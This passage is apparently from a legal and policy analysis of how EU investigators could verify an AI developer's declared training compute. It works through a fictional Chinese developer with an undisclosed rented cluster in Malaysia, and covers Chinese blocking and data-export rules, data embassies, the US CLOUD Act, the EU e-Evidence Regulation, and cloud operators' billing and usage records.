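American courts applying this test have overwhelmingly given more weight to their own country's interest in the evidence, according to Geopolitechs. In one case, the Justice Department demanded in 2017 that three Chinese banks hand over the account records of a Hong Kong company it suspected of laundering money for North Korea. Two of the banks had American branches, while the third had only accounts at American banks, which it used to handle dollar payments.

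The banks answered that Chinese law forbade them to comply and that the department should use the legal-assistance agreement between the two countries. A federal judge in Washington ordered them to produce the records, then held them in contempt and set a fine of $50,000 a day for each bank. An appeals court upheld these rulings in July 2019, reasoning that the records were important, the request was limited to one customer's accounts, and national security was at stake. It also considered the agreement a poor alternative, because China had seldom answered such requests fully and on time.

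Suppose the FTC had a consumer-protection case against the fictional developer and enough of a connection to bring it before an American court. The home cluster's scheduler logs would be important, and a request for 60 days of them would be specific. The logs would have no good substitute, because no outside company bills for those chips. Two facts would weaken the request. The logs originated in China, and misleading customers about compute is less urgent than North Korean weapons. For the rented chips, the judge might well tell the FTC to try the American operator first.

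American courts sometimes defer to Chinese law. In 2021 a federal appeals court in New York threw out a price-fixing judgment against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to fix prices. A company has a much harder time when the dispute is only about documents, rather than conduct that China ordered. It would probably do even worse in the EU, where Mei finds no doctrine that excuses a company when a foreign government orders it to disobey EU law.

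### Telling a real ban from an excuse

Although a genuine ban is probably no defense in Brussels, the Commission still has reason to test whether a claimed ban is genuine, because the result affects what it should do next. A developer that can legally answer but refuses may give in when the Commission threatens a fine. One that could lose its business license in China for answering may pay the fine and still refuse, and the investigator would do better to spend the time on the operator's bills. The reason for a refusal may also affect the size of the fine.

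The investigator should first ask the developer which article of the law forbids disclosure, then which record it covers, where that record is and which company holds it. Nuctech's subsidiaries named the articles and said where the emails were, but they did not show that the articles covered those emails, and the president of the General Court counted that against them. Sometimes the text of the law doesn't forbid disclosure. In 2022 a judge in California ordered the engineering company Syntronic to bring 24 computers from China to the United States for inspection. Syntronic had argued that China's Personal Information Protection Law required its employees' consent, but the judge decided that the law's exception for legal obligations applied. Chinese officials might well read that exception more narrowly, so an investigator should get an opinion from a Chinese lawyer whom the developer hasn't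 hired.

The developer's behavior is also useful evidence. It has presumably declared its 4,000 chips, training time and energy use in the documentation that the AI Act requires, and much of that information comes from records in China. If it sent those figures without seeking permission and raised Article 36 only when the Commission asked about logs, the objection looks selective. The developer could answer that a routine filing is different from a demand by a law-enforcement authority. That reply is fair for a document prepared in advance, but much weaker if the developer has also been answering the Commission's follow-up questions.

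Past enforcement helps show how serious the risk of punishment is, but it is easy to misread. Only one conviction under France's Law 68-678 is widely known, that of a lawyer fined €10,000 in a dispute over an American insurer. The conviction became final in 2007, almost forty years after France passed the law. American judges have used that record to discount French objections. In cases against Chinese banks, they have also noted that the banks could not name any bank that China had punished severely for obeying an American court.

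There also seems to be no public case of a company being punished under Article 36 for answering a foreign regulator. Either Chinese authorities don't enforce the article, or companies obey it. The notices about Nuctech and JD.com make the second explanation more plausible than it was in 2024. They show that senior officials now follow individual disputes, and a company named in a notice is unlikely to escape their attention.

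The best test of a company's willingness to comply is whether it applied for permission. The Commission should ask for a copy of the application, its date and any reply. A developer that wanted to comply would have asked early and for something narrow, such as 60 days of scheduler extracts without employees' names, whereas one that wanted a refusal might wait until the week of the deadline and ask to export every log it owns. A&O Shearman concludes from Nuctech that companies may have to seek exemptions from Chinese authorities or risk sanctions in both the EU and China.

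An application that gets no reply is harder to judge, because CMS knows of no public precedent for an exemption under Decree No. 835 and nobody outside the ministry can say how long a reply normally takes. The investigator could give the developer a fixed period, perhaps two months, and meanwhile ask for a substitute that China might approve more readily, such as monthly chip-hour totals certified by an independent auditor in China. Totals would be much less useful than logs, but if the developer refuses even to ask permission to share them, it is probably not withholding the logs because of Chinese law.

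A company can also seek its own ban. Decree No. 835 lets organizations and individuals suggest that the justice ministry examine a foreign measure, so the developer could request a notice and then tell the Commission that the notice barred it from answering. In a 1958 case about Swiss bank records, the US Supreme Court treated a company that "deliberately courted legal impediments" differently from one that had tried honestly to comply. The Commission could ask the developer to disclose all its contacts with the ministry about the request, but it could not check the answer.

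A cruder version of this tactic is to move records into China after a request arrives. Nuctech's lawyers emphasize that it archived the mailboxes before it was under suspicion, which is a good point if the dates support it. Storage systems normally record when someone copied or deleted a file, so an investigator should ask for those dates along with the logs.

### Which chip records a ban would cover

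In the fictional case, Article 36 protects some useful records but not the most damaging ones:

| Record | Where it is | Does Article 36 require Chinese approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and run logs for the 4,000 home chips | China | Yes |
| Group accounts that show the rent for the Malaysian chips | China | Yes |
| Scheduler logs for the 2,000 rented chips | Singapore or Malaysia | No, unless the only copy is in China |
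| Rental contract and invoices | Singapore | No |
| Operator's bills | United States or Malaysia | No |

If the Commission accepts the figure that the developer declared for its chips at home, it still needs the logs and bills for the rented chips. A Chinese ban on exporting the home logs would then be an inconvenience, but it would not protect the developer. The ban would be a much more serious obstacle if the developer had also understated the home figure, because hardly any outside company has records of the home chips.

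The developer might still cite Article 36 and tell its Singapore subsidiary not to answer. The Commission could reply that the article binds organizations in China and covers data stored in China, while the subsidiary and its logs are in Singapore. The article might apply if an employee in Shanghai downloaded the logs from Singapore and emailed them to Brussels, since the download would put a copy in China. It would be safer for the subsidiary's own staff to send them from Singapore.

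Decree No. 835 could remove that clear boundary. The first two notices did not concern the AI Act, but both involved a European authority asking a prominent Chinese company for internal records, and a demand for a leading AI developer's training logs would fit that pattern well. A ban on assisting the Commission might then cover records in Singapore too. The subsidiary, with a Chinese parent and perhaps Chinese directors, would almost certainly obey the ban.

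If the American operator volunteered its bills after such a notice, it could end up on the Malicious Entity List, and Chinese companies might no longer be allowed to rent from it. The developer could also sue it in China for any loss. An operator with no Chinese customers could ignore these risks, but one that rented 2,000 chips to a Chinese developer's subsidiary probably wants more such business. The Commission should ask the operator for its bills early, before sending the developer a request that might prompt a notice.

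A notice could also forbid the developer from disclosing anything more about the home cluster, even totals. The developer would then need an exemption from the justice ministry, and might also need approval under China's separate data-export rules to send the logs abroad.

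## Data-localization rules and whether compute logs may leave the country

Data-localization rules require certain data to stay in a country or require approval before it is sent abroad. A company that doesn't want to hand over its logs may say only that its data can't leave the country. The investigator should ask which kind of rule the company means, because some barely restrict sending logs abroad.

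A rule that requires a company to keep a local copy of its data does not stop it from sending other copies abroad. Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required companies, including data centers, to keep the last 180 days of their system logs in India. Its guidance lets them store logs abroad too, provided they can produce them for the agency. The rule helps investigators because it requires companies to preserve the logs.

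A duty to keep data only in the country is much stricter. India's central bank has imposed one on payment data since 2018, though its guidance allows a company to share the data with a foreign regulator if the central bank approves.

China mostly relies on a duty to get approval before export, which leaves the decision to an official.

These duties control where data goes and don't in themselves ban helping a foreign authority. A company can therefore often comply by removing the regulated part or letting someone read the data on site. Neither option avoids a blocking statute such as Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which applies wherever the foreign officials are. The developer's home logs could fall under both kinds of rule, and approval under one presumably wouldn't count as approval under the other.

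### What China counts as "important data"

Compute logs held in China would need export approval if they contained "important data". *Part 2—Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies*, SESEC's English version of official Chinese guidance, defines this as data in specific fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision or scale, whose compromise could directly threaten national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. SESEC is a European standards project in China. Before exporting such data, a company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which can approve the transfer if it finds no harm to national security or the public interest.

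Chinese officials could plausibly regard the size of a leading developer's cluster as a national-security matter, but the developer doesn't have to predict whether they will. Since 2024, companies have had to apply for an assessment of important data only if an authority has notified them that they hold some or has published a list that covers it. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, CAC has also indicated that it won't penalize a company for failing to identify important data if there are no sector rules and no authority has notified it.

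The published lists are fairly specific. *China unveils new auto data transfer rules* (Cheng, 2026) reports that guidelines for the car industry identify 27 categories and 51 types of important data. The export list for Beijing's free-trade zone, *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025), includes data on how a region's car-charging network is operating, such as the location, use and billing of chargers. AI was among the five industries on the zone's first list, in 2024. A developer that cites the important-data rules should therefore be able to name the list and the entry, or produce the notice it received.

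A developer that claims its logs are important data should also have the paperwork that status requires. Under rules in force since 20 August 2026, holders of important data must periodically assess their risks and report the results, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*. The first report may not be due yet. But if the developer tells EU regulators that its logs are important data and has never treated them that way in China, it has either invented an excuse or neglected its duties under Chinese law.

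Exporting personal information can also trigger an assessment if it covers more than one million people's ordinary records, or 10,000 people's sensitive ones, since the start of the year, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026). Companies that export fewer ordinary records may have to file a standard contract, but CAC's filing guide sets the minimum for that at 100,000 people. A scheduler log might name a few hundred engineers, far below both thresholds for ordinary records.

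If the logs need an assessment, the procedure suits a business partner better than a regulator. CAC normally has 45 working days to finish after accepting an application, and can take longer. The applicant must also submit a legal agreement that limits how long the foreign recipient may keep the data and restricts passing it on, and the Commission could hardly promise a Chinese company never to show the logs to a court.

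### When viewing counts as exporting

Investigators can't avoid these rules by viewing the logs on a video call. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) explained that a company exports data when it sends the data abroad, or when people or organizations abroad can access data stored in China. If an engineer in Shanghai scrolls through logs stored there while officials watch from Brussels, the developer is exporting whatever is on the screen. CAC's filing guide, which covers personal information, also counts searches from abroad as exports. Whether an export needs approval depends on what the data is.

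This broad definition can also work against the developer. If the Singapore subsidiary's staff can open the home logs, the developer is already exporting them. Either it got approval or it decided that it didn't need any, and the Commission can ask which. (Article 36 would remain, since a subsidiary is not a foreign authority.)

Training data raises the same question, because it had to get to Malaysia. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, carrying 4.8 petabytes of training data for use in a Malaysian data center. If the fictional developer's training data included important data, or personal information about more than a million people in China, the developer needed an assessment before sending it abroad. The application for that assessment would have named the foreign recipient. A developer that denies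 using a foreign cluster would find such an application very hard to explain, so the Commission should ask whether one exists. However, the developer may have sent the data without telling anybody.

### The rules in Malaysia and India

Malaysia has no general rule that keeps company data in the country. Its Personal Data Protection Act restricts transfers of personal data, but since April 2025 companies have been able to send it to any place with a substantially similar law or equivalent protection. The EU should qualify. Companies can also transfer personal data on other grounds, including consent and legal proceedings. Malaysian export rules are therefore a minor obstacle to obtaining the American operator's bills and the subsidiary's scheduler logs.

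India has stricter rules on keeping records and could adopt stricter rules on sharing them. Besides the 180-day rule for logs, CERT-In requires data centers and cloud companies to record who their customers are, who owns those customers, when they rented and for what purpose, and to keep these details for at least five years after the customer leaves. If the fictional cluster were in India, the customer file should still exist long after the logs had gone, though it would show only the purpose the tenant gave the operator.

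India's data-protection rules of November 2025, which take effect in stages, let the government set conditions for making personal data available to a foreign state. This power is close to a blocking statute, but it covers only personal data, so it wouldn't stop an operator from disclosing chip-hours.

### Sorting the compute records

Companies often store all these records together, which makes it easy to treat the whole archive as being as sensitive as its most sensitive file. The investigator should therefore ask for each kind of record separately. The table gives the likely treatment of each, leaving aside blocking statutes and confidentiality clauses.

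| Record | What makes it sensitive | China | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours and invoices | Trade secrets | No export approval unless a list or notice covers them | No general restriction |
| Scheduler logs with staff names | Personal information; detail about the cluster | Same, and too few people for a filing | Personal-data rules apply to the names |
| Power and network data | May reveal how the grid or a network operates | More likely to count as important data, especially for a whole region | No general restriction, but utilities may have their own rules |
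| Training data | Personal, copyrighted or security-related material | Assessment likely for large sets of personal information | Personal-data rules apply |
| Model weights | The developer's most valuable secret | May need a technology-export license | No general data-export restriction |

The entry for power data is inferred from how the Beijing list treats car chargers. One building's meter readings reveal much less about the grid than data from a regional charging network does, but a Chinese official could still treat the two as similar. A request for one site's hourly totals would be easier to approve than a request for the supplier's records.

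The records that are hardest to export are those an investigator least needs to take out of the country. The fictional model trained on 13.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 55 terabytes of text, but the model formula uses only the number of tokens, which someone can count where the data is stored. From the weights, it uses only the number of active parameters, which someone can also count on site.

### Data embassies and the Saudi draft

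A data embassy reverses the usual rule that the law of the host state governs data stored there. Estonia created the first one in Luxembourg to protect backups of government data. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains that the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies, doesn't cover these sites, so each depends on a special agreement between the two states.

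Some governments want to extend the idea to commercial computing. Bahrain has passed a law that lets foreign law govern designated cloud environments, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). The Abu Dhabi company G42 is offering "digital embassies" to foreign governments, and Malaysia's digital minister discussed them at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026).

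Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law is the most relevant law for a rented training cluster. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) compares the law's three types of site. A foreign government would run a "private hub" for its own use. In an "extended hub", an operator would host data under a foreign country's law, with an agreement between that country's government and Saudi Arabia's. A "virtual hub" would be open to ordinary customers of an approved Saudi company, and each customer's content would be governed by the law of the state where that customer is domiciled or incorporated.

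As far as public sources show, the draft is not yet law. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the kingdom had not enacted the draft. The World Economic Forum still called it a draft later that year. In July, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) listed many new Saudi policies on AI and data, but not this one. For now, an investigator should assume that ordinary Saudi law applies.

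If the draft passes, the customer's nationality will matter a great deal. If the Singapore subsidiary had rented its 2,000 chips in a Saudi virtual hub, Singapore's authorities could order the production or preservation of its content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final court orders, according to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025). Brussels would have to persuade Singapore, but might not need a separate decision from Saudi Arabia.

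If the Chinese developer had rented the chips in its own name, China could become the designated state. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft law as giving that state's courts and authorities "exclusive jurisdiction" over the content. The developer could then have its logs under Chinese control without storing them in China. Saudi Arabia could still act against harm to itself or another state, but an understated compute claim is unlikely to count as such harm. One of the firm's lawyers suggests that the hubs could let the EU's AI Act apply in Saudi Arabia without complex procedures. That seems right for European customers, but it would do little to help investigate a Chinese one.

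The draft defines "customer content" as what customers and their users store, transmit or process, which would probably include scheduler logs on the rented machines. The operator's own bills and meter readings fall outside that definition, so Saudi law should continue to govern them. A private hub would be much harder to investigate because Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency such as a fire, and a state laboratory could train a model there with almost no interference.

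The Saudi authority would also keep a register of all hubs and the foreign states linked to them, which would help with tracing if investigators could see it. If Saudi Arabia ended a virtual-hub arrangement, the protections would normally last another 120 days so that customers could move their data. An investigator would have to get a preservation order before the logs were moved along with that data.

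### When the logs have to stay

If China won't let the home cluster's logs leave the country but will allow a more limited disclosure, the developer could offer only the total chip-hours. For 4,000 chips running for 1,440 hours, that would be 5.76 million chip-hours. This total contains no names and few technical secrets, but it barely supports the compute claim, because a developer that invented the claim could invent a total to match.

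Totals are more useful when they split the hours by month, site and project, especially if an outside company's bills can confirm them. For the rented chips, even a rough split might be enough, because the investigator has to tie only about 41% of the chips' work to the declared model.

Redacted logs keep much more of the evidence. The developer can remove names and project descriptions but leave the job numbers, start and finish times, and chip counts. The investigator can then add up the hours and look for gaps in the numbering. Replacing each name with a code is better than deleting it, because the codes show which jobs the same team ran. But Chinese law still treats coded names as personal information as long as somebody can reverse the code.

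Redaction also lets the developer remove rows it wants to hide. The investigator can ask for a cryptographic hash of the full log before redaction starts. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the string. If an expert later sees the original log, the hash will show whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it was accurate to begin with.

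Investigators who review files inside the country can see the originals and question the people who made them, as American inspectors did with Chinese companies' audit papers under a 2022 agreement. This requires the host state's consent, and in China the developer would still need approval under Article 36. Taking notes home could also count as an export. The main drawback is that a court in Europe can't examine a file that stayed in Shanghai. Signed extracts would help, as would a sealed copy held by a custodian both sides accept.

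The World Economic Forum recommends a similar arrangement for data embassies, in which a joint commission regularly reviews machine measurements and audit results. But the commission would be meant to reassure the state that owns the data, and an outside regulator would have to negotiate a seat on it.

The weakest acceptable option is a local expert who examines everything and reports only conclusions. The Commission couldn't check the expert's reasoning and would have to trust someone who lives under Chinese law and may depend on Chinese clients. The report might also need approval before it left the country. A general opinion that the compute claim "appears reasonable" would therefore be nearly worthless.

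A narrow factual question is safer, particularly one whose answer the expert can't soften. In the fictional case, the Commission could ask the expert how many chips the run's configuration file lists. An unaltered file would show 6,000, not the declared 4,000.

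## Getting usage records from the cloud provider

The cloud provider in the fictional case is the American operator that rented 2,000 chips in Malaysia to the developer's Singapore subsidiary. Its bills are the best independent evidence of the missing compute, because the operator has no stake in the compute claim. But most laws that can force a cloud company to hand over customer records apply only to criminal cases, and checking a compute claim is an administrative inquiry.

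### What the operator can see

The idea of using cloud companies to check on AI developers comes from banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power. They pointed out that these companies already bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into a number of operations. A cloud company can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall an exported chip.

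Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, then examined what cloud companies could do in practice. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and conducted six interviews with commercial ones. Their findings on what an operator knows come down to this:

| Kind of data | Examples | Does the operator have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
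| Customer details | Name, billing address, network addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it down |
| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some operators | Partly, in the same way |
| The job itself | Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable |

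An operator can therefore be sure that somebody rented 2,000 chips for 60 days but be wrong about who it was. This would matter if a friendly businessman had set up the Singapore company.

Operators can't see the job itself because they have deliberately blocked their own access. Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys. All three also sell "confidential computing", which runs a job in an isolated part of the hardware that the operator's staff can't read. Heim and colleagues conclude that an operator can't verify which data a customer trained on without directly inspecting the customer's code or data. They hope confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but that needs more development.

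An operator can often make a good guess about the type of job. A large training run uses many chips at a steady rate for weeks, and its machines exchange data in regular patterns and send little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished AI jobs of ten different model designs with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt the software would be as accurate in commercial data centers, because researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high if every error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

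The error rate is less of a problem for an investigator who already suspects a particular cluster, because a wrong guess leads only to more questions. A bigger problem is that the European rules count the main run but not failed experiments. From the outside, a full-scale experiment that failed after three weeks would look the same as three weeks of the main run.

### What the bill proves about the 2,000 chips

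A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The bill for 2.88 million chip-hours therefore sets a ceiling:

2,880,000 × 3.6 × 10^18 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

Heim and colleagues call this kind of calculation compute accounting. The ceiling has to assume the fastest number format the run could have used, and an 8-bit format would double the ceiling.

A ceiling is most useful for showing that a developer stayed below the threshold. Suppose the bill had shown only 150 chips over the same 60 days. Even at full speed in an 8-bit format, they could have done no more than about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The declared home figure is about 1.7 × 10^24 short of the threshold, so the Malaysian site could not have pushed the total over it. The investigator might still want to know why the developer had not declared the site.

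With 2,000 chips, the ceiling is far above the gap, so the result depends on how hard the chips worked and how much of that work belonged to the declared model:

| Average utilization | Compute from the rented chips | Share that must belong to the declared run to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 82% |
| 40% | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 41% |
| 60% | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 27% |

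Machine data could narrow the range of utilization, but it is easy to misread. The most common measure of how busy a chip is shows the share of time it was running anything at all. This can be close to 100% while the chip achieves only 40% of its peak arithmetic speed. In that case, an investigator who used the measure as the utilization figure in the machine formula would get an estimate more than twice as high as it should be.

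Traffic between the machines would help with the last column. If all 2,000 chips exchanged data in one steady pattern for 60 days, they were almost certainly working on one job. Experiments would normally appear as smaller groups of machines that start and stop at different times. The traffic data is the best evidence the operator holds against the developer's strongest defense, that the Malaysian chips were running something else.

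Records of traffic leaving the building might be even better evidence. The fictional run used the Malaysian and Chinese clusters at the same time, so the two sites had to keep exchanging updates. One uncompressed copy of 150 billion parameters takes up about 300 gigabytes at two bytes each. Encryption would hide the contents of these transfers but not their size or timing. If the operator's network records showed large, regular transfers to and from China throughout the 60 days, the developer would struggle to claim that the Malaysian work was a separate experiment. A developer could compress the updates or route them through a third country, so the absence of such a pattern would prove little.

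### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails from its data center in Dublin. The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when communications and cloud companies may disclose customer data and sets out how American authorities can obtain it.

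The government argued that the warrant involved no official act in Ireland, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States. A federal appeals court disagreed in July 2016. It applied much the same presumption against foreign reach as the British judges later did in KBR. It also reasoned that the Act's purpose was to protect privacy, and that the invasion would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the emails.

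The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but a month later Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. A cloud company subject to American jurisdiction must now produce customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and in April the Supreme Court declared the case moot.

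The CLOUD Act would stop the operator from refusing an American order on the ground that the records are in Malaysia. But it gave American agencies no new legal basis for requesting records, and it gave the European Commission no power.

### Which records need a court order

The legal process an American authority must use depends on the type of record. It can use a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval in advance, to get a short list of account details: the customer's name and address, session times and durations, the length and type of service, network addresses, and how the customer paid. Any other record about the customer normally requires a court order, for which the authority must show that the record is relevant to "an ongoing criminal investigation". Stored content usually requires a warrant.

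Congress wrote these categories for telephone and email accounts. Applied to a training cluster, they probably work like this:

| Record | What an American authority needs | Available in a civil investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity, rental dates, type of service, paying bank account | Subpoena | Yes |
| Chip-hours | Subpoena if they count as session durations; otherwise a court order | Disputable |
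| Power draw, network traffic, machine data | Court order | No |
| Code, training data and logs that the customer stored | Warrant | No |

Suppose the FTC were investigating whether the developer had misled American customers. With a subpoena or the FTC's own equivalent, it could learn that the Singapore subsidiary had rented machines in Malaysia, when the rental started and which bank account was used to pay. It could argue that chip-hours are a record of how long each session lasted. The operator could reply that a duration doesn't include the number of chips. No court appears to have decided this. The FTC couldn't get the power and network data, because it doesn't conduct criminal investigations.

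These limits protect customers of computing services offered "to the public". A company that rents out only space and electricity probably doesn't provide such a service, and an operator that builds a cluster for a single tenant under a negotiated contract might not either. If so, these companies' usage records would be ordinary business records, and the FTC could demand all of them. A civil agency might therefore get power data more easily for a private, purpose-built cluster than for an ordinary cloud account.

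American authorities can also require a cloud company to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a subpoena or court order. This could be valuable in a compute case because an operator has little commercial reason to keep minute-by-minute power readings for as long as it keeps billing records.

### Agreements with Britain and Australia

The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to make agreements with other governments that let each side's authorities send orders directly to the other's companies. The British agreement took effect in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024. According to the US Justice Department, Britain sent American companies more than 20,000 requests in the first two years of the British agreement, nearly all for wiretaps. American authorities sent British companies about 60.

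The British agreement defines the data it covers broadly enough for a compute inquiry. The definition includes data that a company processes for a user and metadata about the processing. Records of which machines ran and for how long would fit it quite well, but it is less clear whether power readings for a whole data hall would.

But both agreements cover only serious crime, which they define as an offense with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Under the AI Act, the penalty for understating training compute is a fine, not a prison sentence. Britain couldn't send an order on the EU's behalf either, because the CLOUD Act forbids a partner government to use its orders to obtain information for a third government. The EU and the United States began negotiating their own agreement in 2019, but it would also have to be limited to serious crime, because the CLOUD Act requires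 that limit.

### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one EU country can order a cloud company that serves European customers to produce data, wherever the company stores it. The company must have an office or legal representative in the EU to receive such orders. It normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it disobeys. If the American operator had enough European customers, a European judge or prosecutor would have direct leverage over it.

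However, the regulation applies only to criminal proceedings, and the Commission can't issue orders under it. A national prosecutor could use it if the case also involved a crime, such as the developer forging an invoice or defrauding European investors. The prosecutor would have to need the records for that criminal case and couldn't order them just to pass them on to the Commission.

The regulation divides non-content data into subscriber data and traffic data. A training cluster's chip-hours and network records should qualify as one or the other, although the regulation's examples mostly concern messages and logins. Subscriber data includes the customer's identity and the type and duration of the service, and a prosecutor can order it for any offense. Traffic data includes information that the company's systems generate about the service, such as times, durations and sizes. Only a judge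 can order traffic data, and the offense must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The operator could also argue that the regulation doesn't apply to its service. A company that processes customers' data is covered only if storing data is "a defining component" of what it sells. A cluster rented with enough storage for the training data probably meets that test. If the operator rents out bare machines and charges separately for a small amount of storage, the answer is less clear.

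### Asking with the customer's consent

Since none of these laws lets the Commission compel the American operator, it has to ask for the records. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars public cloud companies from volunteering customer records to a "governmental entity", with exceptions such as emergencies, but it defines that term as American federal, state and local bodies. The companies may disclose records other than content to anyone else, including foreign authorities. The Act would therefore let the operator voluntarily give its chip-hour records to the Commission, although it generally couldn't volunteer them to the US government.

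IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need". Those reports might alert American officials to a suspicious rental, but the bill wouldn't require any operator to confirm a compute claim.

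The operator's contract with the subsidiary may still forbid the operator from volunteering the records. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies share customer records to comply with legal obligations, such as an enforceable government request. The Commission's request would not be enforceable, so the operator would risk a lawsuit from the subsidiary by handing them over.

The customer can remove this risk by consenting. In its Article 91 request, the Commission should ask the developer to have its Singapore subsidiary sign a letter authorizing the operator to send the subsidiary's bills and usage records directly to the Commission. Because the developer owns the subsidiary, it can't easily claim that it has no control over whether the letter is signed. Sending the bills directly also prevents the developer from editing them first. Consent would help an American agency too, because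 it is one of the exceptions that let a cloud company disclose records without a court order.

The letter doesn't have to name the operator. In it, the developer and its affiliates could authorize any company that has rented them computing power to disclose how much they used. The Commission could then show the letter to every large operator in Southeast Asia and ask whether the developer or any of its affiliates had been a customer. A developer with no hidden cluster would lose some privacy by signing, but not much else.

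A request for consent alerts the developer, so the Commission should first ask the operator, in confidence, to keep its records and volunteer what it can. If the operator says it needs its customer's permission, the Commission can ask the developer for the consent letter.

### Rules that would make operators identify customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have created some of these records automatically. It would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, following an order from the end of Donald Trump's first term about foreign hackers who used American cloud services. Following Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, it would also have required them to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

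According to Lu, a report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. In the fictional case, such a report could have put the Singapore subsidiary's name and the source of its money on file in Washington before anyone in Brussels became suspicious.

But the trigger for these reports was badly designed. It depended partly on what the model could do, and Lu points out that the draft didn't explain who would determine that or how. An operator that can't see the model can't easily judge whether it could help a hacker. Egan and Heim had recommended a threshold based on total operations, which an operator can estimate from its own bills. They added that cloud companies would have to work together to catch customers who split their work among several providers.

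Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The earlier order could still support the identity checks, but the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. American cloud companies therefore have no general duty to tell the government that a foreign customer is training a large model.

Congress has focused on who may use American chips remotely. A bill introduced in July 2023 would have barred companies from giving users in China or Macau cloud access to restricted chips. The House of Representatives passed a broader Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, and a new version in January 2026, to bring remote access under export-control law. In November 2026 the executive branch issued a regulation imposing the license requirement on operators that serve Chinese-owned customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS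 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim was to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

The November rule is the closest thing to a customer-identification rule now in force, because it requires operators and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers. Its limit is based on computing capacity, not the number of operations in a training run, and is equivalent to 750 of the fictional chips. At 40% utilization, those chips would need about 386 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule's limit is therefore low enough to cover nearly any single rented cluster that could cross that threshold within a year, if the tenant is Chinese-owned. The customer test would not apply if a French developer rented the same chips.

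The rule may also improve the evidence indirectly. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. This would give an operator a much clearer record of what those customers used. The agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It would help investigators a lot if the agency also required operators to keep a record of each customer's monthly chip-hours.

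### Privacy, lost business and sovereignty

Lu argues that forced monitoring could violate the Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. In her view, customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private, even when a cloud company stores it. If an operator monitors its customers only because the government wants it to, a court may treat the operator as the government's agent. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may also prevent the government from forcing operators to write decryption software.

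These objections are serious when a rule requires operators to look inside customers' jobs, but much weaker when the government asks only for chip-hours. American courts have long given less protection to information that people give a company in the ordinary course of business, and Lu accepts that this may include usage figures. She also thinks the government can probably require operators to disclose routine compute data, though not subjective judgments about whether a model is dangerous. Operators already measure chip-hours for billing, so they wouldn't be monitoring anyone on the government's behalf.

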